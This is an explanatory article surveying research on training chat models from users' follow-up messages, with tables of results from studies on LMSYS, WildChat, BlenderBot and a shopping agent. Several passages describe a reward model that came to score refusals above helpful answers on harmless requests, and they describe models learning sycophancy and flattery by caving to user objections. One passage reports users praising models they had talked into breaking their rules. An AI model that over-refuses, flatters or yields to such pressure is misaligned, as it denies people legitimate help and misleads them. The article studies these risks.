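A coding assistant can learn from the code that a user finally leaves in the file. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this method at Tencent Cloud to raise the share of accepted suggestions from 25.7% to 35.7%. Most conversations don't produce such a file, but many include another message from the user. Someone who asks about putting all their savings into a friend's company might respond to the chatbot's answer with thanks, a correction, a rephrased question, or a complaint. Unlike a thumbs-down, a written complaint can explain what was wrong with the answer.

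Researchers have studied these messages mostly in two public collections, each with about a million conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where many people go to test and compare models. WildChat comes from people who shared their chats in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models.

### Kinds of feedback and how common they are

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts feedback into five categories. One author read 223 English conversations from LMSYS and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of them. The examples in the table are invented.

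| Category | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "What I mean is, how much could I safely invest?" | 37 |
| Asking for something the reply left out | "And if I need the money back?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | "No, he wants a loan, not an investor." | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | "Great, thank you!" | 9 |

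Praise is rare, probably because correcting a chatbot gets the user a better answer and thanking it does not.

Estimates of how much feedback users give in their replies vary widely, even for the same collection. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labelled 17% as negative and 1% as positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) also counted messages that refine or repeat a request, and their figures come to about 45% of follow-ups. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations by hand and marked 165 of 179 follow-ups, or 92%, as feedback.

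Part of the gap comes from conversation length. Liu and colleagues read conversations with about six user messages each, more than twice the WildChat average, and Jin and colleagues found that refinements and corrections make up 83% of what users write after the fifth turn. The rest comes largely from differences in definition, since "Now make it shorter" can be counted as a criticism of the last reply or as the next step in the work.

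Models have trouble detecting feedback, too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open model, to find the 101 cases. It found 58 of them but flagged 134 passages in all, so 43% of its flags were correct. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a better prompt with examples, but on whole conversations it found only 36% of the feedback, and 61% of its flags were correct. Newer models seem to do better. Peng and colleagues checked 200 labels from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b by hand and found that its labels for praise and complaint were mostly accurate.

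Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that even imperfect labels are useful for training. They took a model that had never been trained to chat and fine-tuned it on 8,448 replies that users had apparently praised. GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's in 78% of comparisons, but the figure was 75% when they used the same number of randomly chosen replies. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on any conversations at all, and very little came from selecting replies that users had praised.

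### Long replies, joyful replies and controversy

A developer can also use cruder signals that don't require judging what the user meant. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried several on 3.1 million replies from BlenderBot 3. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict how the user would respond, for example with at least 20 words or with an expression of joy. A small version of BlenderBot then drafted 20 replies to each message, and the researchers kept the one with the highest classifier score.

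Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with those of the ordinary chatbot. The lead in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. A language model judged whether replies were controversial or unfriendly, and its labels matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time.

| Signal used to choose replies | Lead | Controversial | Unfriendly |
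|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| User writes again | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| User writes something positive, at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| User writes something joyful, at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked people into writing again. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 200 replies per signal. In a test of that size, chance could plausibly explain the rise in controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, but is unlikely to explain the fall to 8.5%.

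The 20-word signal produced the replies that crowdworkers liked best, although more of them were unfriendly. An angry tirade can run to 20 words, so the signal rewards some replies that annoy people along with many that interest them. The joy signal avoids this problem but may reward flattery, which also makes people happy. The researchers did not test for sycophancy, but their closest measure, insincerity, rose from 20% to 22.5% with the joy signal. They also warn that a chatbot that avoids controversy may avoid serious subjects such as injustice.

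### Where learning from complaints helped

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint is useful in training, beyond the fact that the user complained. They collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini answer them again, with or without showing it the complaint. They then fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 of the new answers at a time.

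GPT-4 scored answers to two sets of questions. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions written by researchers. WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users, and Liu and colleagues used 500 of them. The table gives the scores after training on WildChat data.

| Training material | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
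| Old replies, marked good or bad by users' reactions | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on answers written in light of the user's complaint gave the best results on the short questions. On the longer requests, it did much worse than training on answers written from scratch, and Vicuna scored lower than it had at the start. Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests already state clearly what the person wants, and that training a model to guess unspoken wishes may make it follow clear instructions less closely. For example, if users ask for a 500-word summary and then want it shorter, the model may learn to write too little whenever someone asks for 500 words.

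Praise carries a different risk because users tended to give it when a model went along with improper requests. Liu and colleagues reproduce one exchange in which a user talked a model into breaking its rules and then praised the reply. In LMSYS, users often gave such praise as part of an attack, to encourage the model to do something harmful. The researchers did not test whether their trained models had become more harmful or sycophantic.

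Users can also complain unfairly when a model has correctly refused a request. Refusals made up less than 3% of the replies Liu and colleagues examined, including those that drew no complaint, but Peng and colleagues show why a developer should not ignore them. They trained a reward model on 186,000 replies from WildChat, labelled from 1 to 4 by how satisfied the user seemed. They found and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3%, where the user had complained about a proper refusal.

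With the corrections, the smaller of their two reward models scored a proper refusal above an improper answer in 90.4% of tests, compared with 28.5% without them. But on harmless requests, the share of tests in which it scored a helpful answer above a refusal fell from 97% to 72%. A few hundred labels changed a model that scored answers higher for nearly every request into one that scored refusals higher too often. These tests directly measure one kind of harm, but they do not cover sycophancy.

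### Rewriting the reply and building a profile

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also have a model rewrite replies using the user messages that refine or correct them, but they add a short profile of each user. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. It writes each profile by summarising the user's past conversations, and might record that the person likes statistics and brief answers.

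Each rewrite forms a pair with the original reply. Training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from such pairs by increasing this quantity:

$$J_{\text{pair}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{+}\mid x,u)}{p_0(y^{+}\mid x,u)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y^{-}\mid x,u)}{p_0(y^{-}\mid x,u)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $u$ is the user's profile, $y^{+}$ is the rewrite and $y^{-}$ is the original reply. As before, $p_0$ is the starting model, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Before training, both fractions equal one and $\sigma$ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original, $\sigma$ rises to 0.8 with $\beta=1$, but only to 0.53 with $\beta=0.1$. Since every probability depends on $u$, the model can learn to give a reply only to users with certain profiles.

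Many requests get no useful follow-up. For these, the model writes 64 replies, which are scored by a reward model that has access to the profile. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring replies form the pair.

To test the rewriting method, the researchers held back the last five conversations of each of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model read the users' earlier chats and judged whether each user would prefer the new model's reply or ChatGPT's original one. With a profile in its prompt, the untrained Llama won 31.3% of these comparisons, and the trained version won 54.9%. A version trained on replies rewritten from scratch, without the users' feedback, won 47.3%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on that feedback. In a smaller study, ten people preferred the trained model's replies to the original Llama's in 72.6% of cases.

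Jin and colleagues used a reward model to discard any rewrite that scored below the original reply, along with other poor material. Without this filtering, the gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The model also learned more from 1,268 users' data than from the same amount of data from ten users, and Peng and colleagues likewise found that more users produced a better reward model. Drawing on many people would also limit the influence of any one troll.

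The study judged replies by how well they suited the user and followed the request. It did not test for sycophancy, although a flattering reply can suit a user very well. The profiles also resemble the notes that let the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment identify vulnerable users. Recording that someone likes statistics is fairly safe, but recording that they want encouragement for their investment plans could lead to bad advice. Filtering may remove some harmful rewrites, but only those the reward model scores poorly.

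### Reading the old reply in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models. They rely on the fact that a model can often correct itself once it has read a complaint. Their method calculates how the complaint would have changed the probability of each piece of the reply:

$$A_i=\log\frac{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})}{p_\theta(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}$$

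The user's next message is $o$, and $y_i$ is the piece of the reply at position $i$. To calculate the top line, the researchers add $o$ to the prompt, describe it as a future message that should guide the answer, and run the same model over the reply again. Training makes a piece more likely in the same situation if $A_i$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

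| Piece of the reply | Probability when written | Probability in hindsight | $A_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.13 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The comma gets almost all of the penalty, because the reply should have ended after "YES". Once the model has written the comma, "water is wet" is about as likely with the user's complaint in the prompt as without it. Training makes the comma less likely after "YES" and the alternatives, mainly ending the reply, more likely. If the model gave ending the reply a probability of 0.30 without the complaint and 0.97 with it, repeated training on such exchanges would move the first probability towards 0.97. A thumbs-down on the whole reply would also have penalized the correct "YES".

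A user's next message should change the model's probabilities very little if it is unrelated to the reply. In another example, a user receives a draft email and then asks for 27 times 4. The values of $A_i$ were close to zero throughout, so the model would have learned almost nothing from the exchange.

The researchers trained several small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five main measures. For example, its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares its answers with a reference model's, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding questions. When trained on randomly selected conversations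 instead, Qwen3-8B gained less on AlpacaEval and IFEval and lost 0.6 points on the difficult questions.

These gains are modest, but the Qwen models were learning from complaints about mistakes made by older OpenAI models. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those models' replies instead cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who preferred short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new one. This helps users who change their minds, but it also means a persistent user could quickly push a model in a bad direction.

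Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test for sycophancy or harm, and they acknowledge that the method cannot tell well-meant feedback from an attack. Their theory suggests that flattery is a risk. Under idealised assumptions, adding up $A_i$ over a whole reply gives the user's private reward for it, minus a normalising term, so the method maximises users' approval even though they don't explicitly rate replies.

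The danger depends on how easily the model gives in to objections. Suppose the user with the savings answers cautious advice with "I was hoping you'd be more supportive." If the model would still give the same advice after reading this, the cautious words keep roughly the same probability in hindsight, and training changes little. If it would give in, those words become less likely, and the model learns to encourage users before they object. Real models give in to some extent. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users argued with it. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the hindsight prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but they have not tested this.

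### Corrections for everyone and preferences for some

A model can overgeneralize even from sincere feedback. In another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" receive strongly negative values. The model would then write more formally for other people who want help with work emails, including those who like "Hey".

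In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by splitting each message into separate points and comparing each point with the original request. Let $V$ be the set of all fully acceptable answers to that request, and $V_c$ the answers in $V$ that satisfy point $c$. The point is a fix if $V_c=V$, meaning every acceptable answer must satisfy it. It is a preference if $V_c$ contains some but not all of the acceptable answers. They discard points that are unclear, unrelated to the request or in conflict with it.

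If the person with the savings had already mentioned needing the money next year, "You forgot I need it next year" would be a fix. "Explain it with an example" would be a preference. The model being trained sorts these replies, and it should discard "Just tell me it's a good idea" because that conflicts with the request for sound advice. A sycophantic model might accept it as a preference instead.

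The researchers train two small sets of extra weights on top of the unchanged model. One set, the Generalist, learns fixes through the hindsight comparison, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The other, the Specialist, learns from preferences. It reads the request and the Generalist's answer, then leaves the answer alone or gives instructions for revising it. In tests with Ministral3-14B, the Specialist changed fewer than one answer in five.

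Qwen3-8B classed 19% of the points in real WildChat feedback as fixes, 43% as preferences and 38% as unusable. By this estimate, only about a fifth of this feedback should have changed the model's behaviour for everyone. Ministral3-14B scored 2.1 points lower on IFEval when the researchers taught it fixes and preferences together as default behaviour than when they kept the two apart.

With simulated users, the method raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 on a benchmark for learning from feedback. Hindsight training on whole messages scored 49.6. The gains were smaller with real feedback. Ministral3-14B improved by 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, but its win rate rose by only 1.1 points according to Peng and colleagues' reward model. One likely reason is that simulated users are unusually helpful. An automatic check found relevant, specific and usable feedback in 97%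 of the simulated tasks and only 50.4% of the real ones. The main benchmarks measured instruction-following, answer quality and knowledge, and none tested for sycophancy.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, treats purchases and written comments separately. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the product the customer bought is at the top of its list, 0.5 if it is third, and less further down. Purchases are rare and don't show why other recommendations failed, so the agent also learns from customers' criticisms and comparisons, using a version of the hindsight method. The researchers leave out messages that merely change the subject. They report better recommendations, more helpful replies and a closer match to user satisfaction. A purchase is still only a proxy, since a persuasive agent can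 sell people things they later regret buying.

### What model judges miss

Most of these studies used language models to judge whether training had worked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that such judges undervalue feedback, and that this explains the disappointing results of Liu and colleagues.

The researchers took strong answers to 500 difficult requests and had a model damage each in four ways. For example, one damaged answer recommends a database command that deletes every user account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without feedback explaining how to fix the fault. The researchers also repeated the test on 1,000 cases of real user feedback. The last column covers only cases where the answer written with feedback solved the problem and the other did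 not, so a good judge should always have chosen the one written with feedback.

| Test | Solved without feedback | Solved with feedback | Judge chose the solved answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Damaged answers, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real feedback, larger model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real feedback, smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

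The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, often chose an answer that still contained the fault or called the comparison a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that answers written without feedback contained more changes of style, which seemed to appeal to the judge. Models were also worse at judging problems they could not solve themselves. The larger of the two models, acting as judge, chose the smaller model's corrected answer 87.7% of the time on problems it could solve unaided and 72.2% on problems it needed feedback to solve. Just telling a model that its answer was wrong raised the share of problems solved by 3.4 points for the larger model and 10.3 for the smaller.

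The results for damaged answers are convincing because the researchers knew what the fault was. With real feedback, another model labeled a problem as solved if the new answer did what the user asked. A human annotator agreed only weakly with those labels (0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). An answer that followed a mistaken complaint could also count as solving the problem, and the judge might then have been right to reject it. The experiment did not test for sycophancy, and the feedback on the damaged answers was correct by design.

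Nobody trained a model in this study either, so it only partly addresses Liu and colleagues' findings. A biased judge may have marked down some of their complaint-informed answers on WildBench. But GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, where training on the same answers helped, so bias alone does not easily explain the different results on the two tests. In an earlier comparison, Liu and colleagues gave a reward model the user's complaint, and it scored the complaint-informed answers higher than answers written from scratch in only 48% of LMSYS cases and 44% of WildChat cases.
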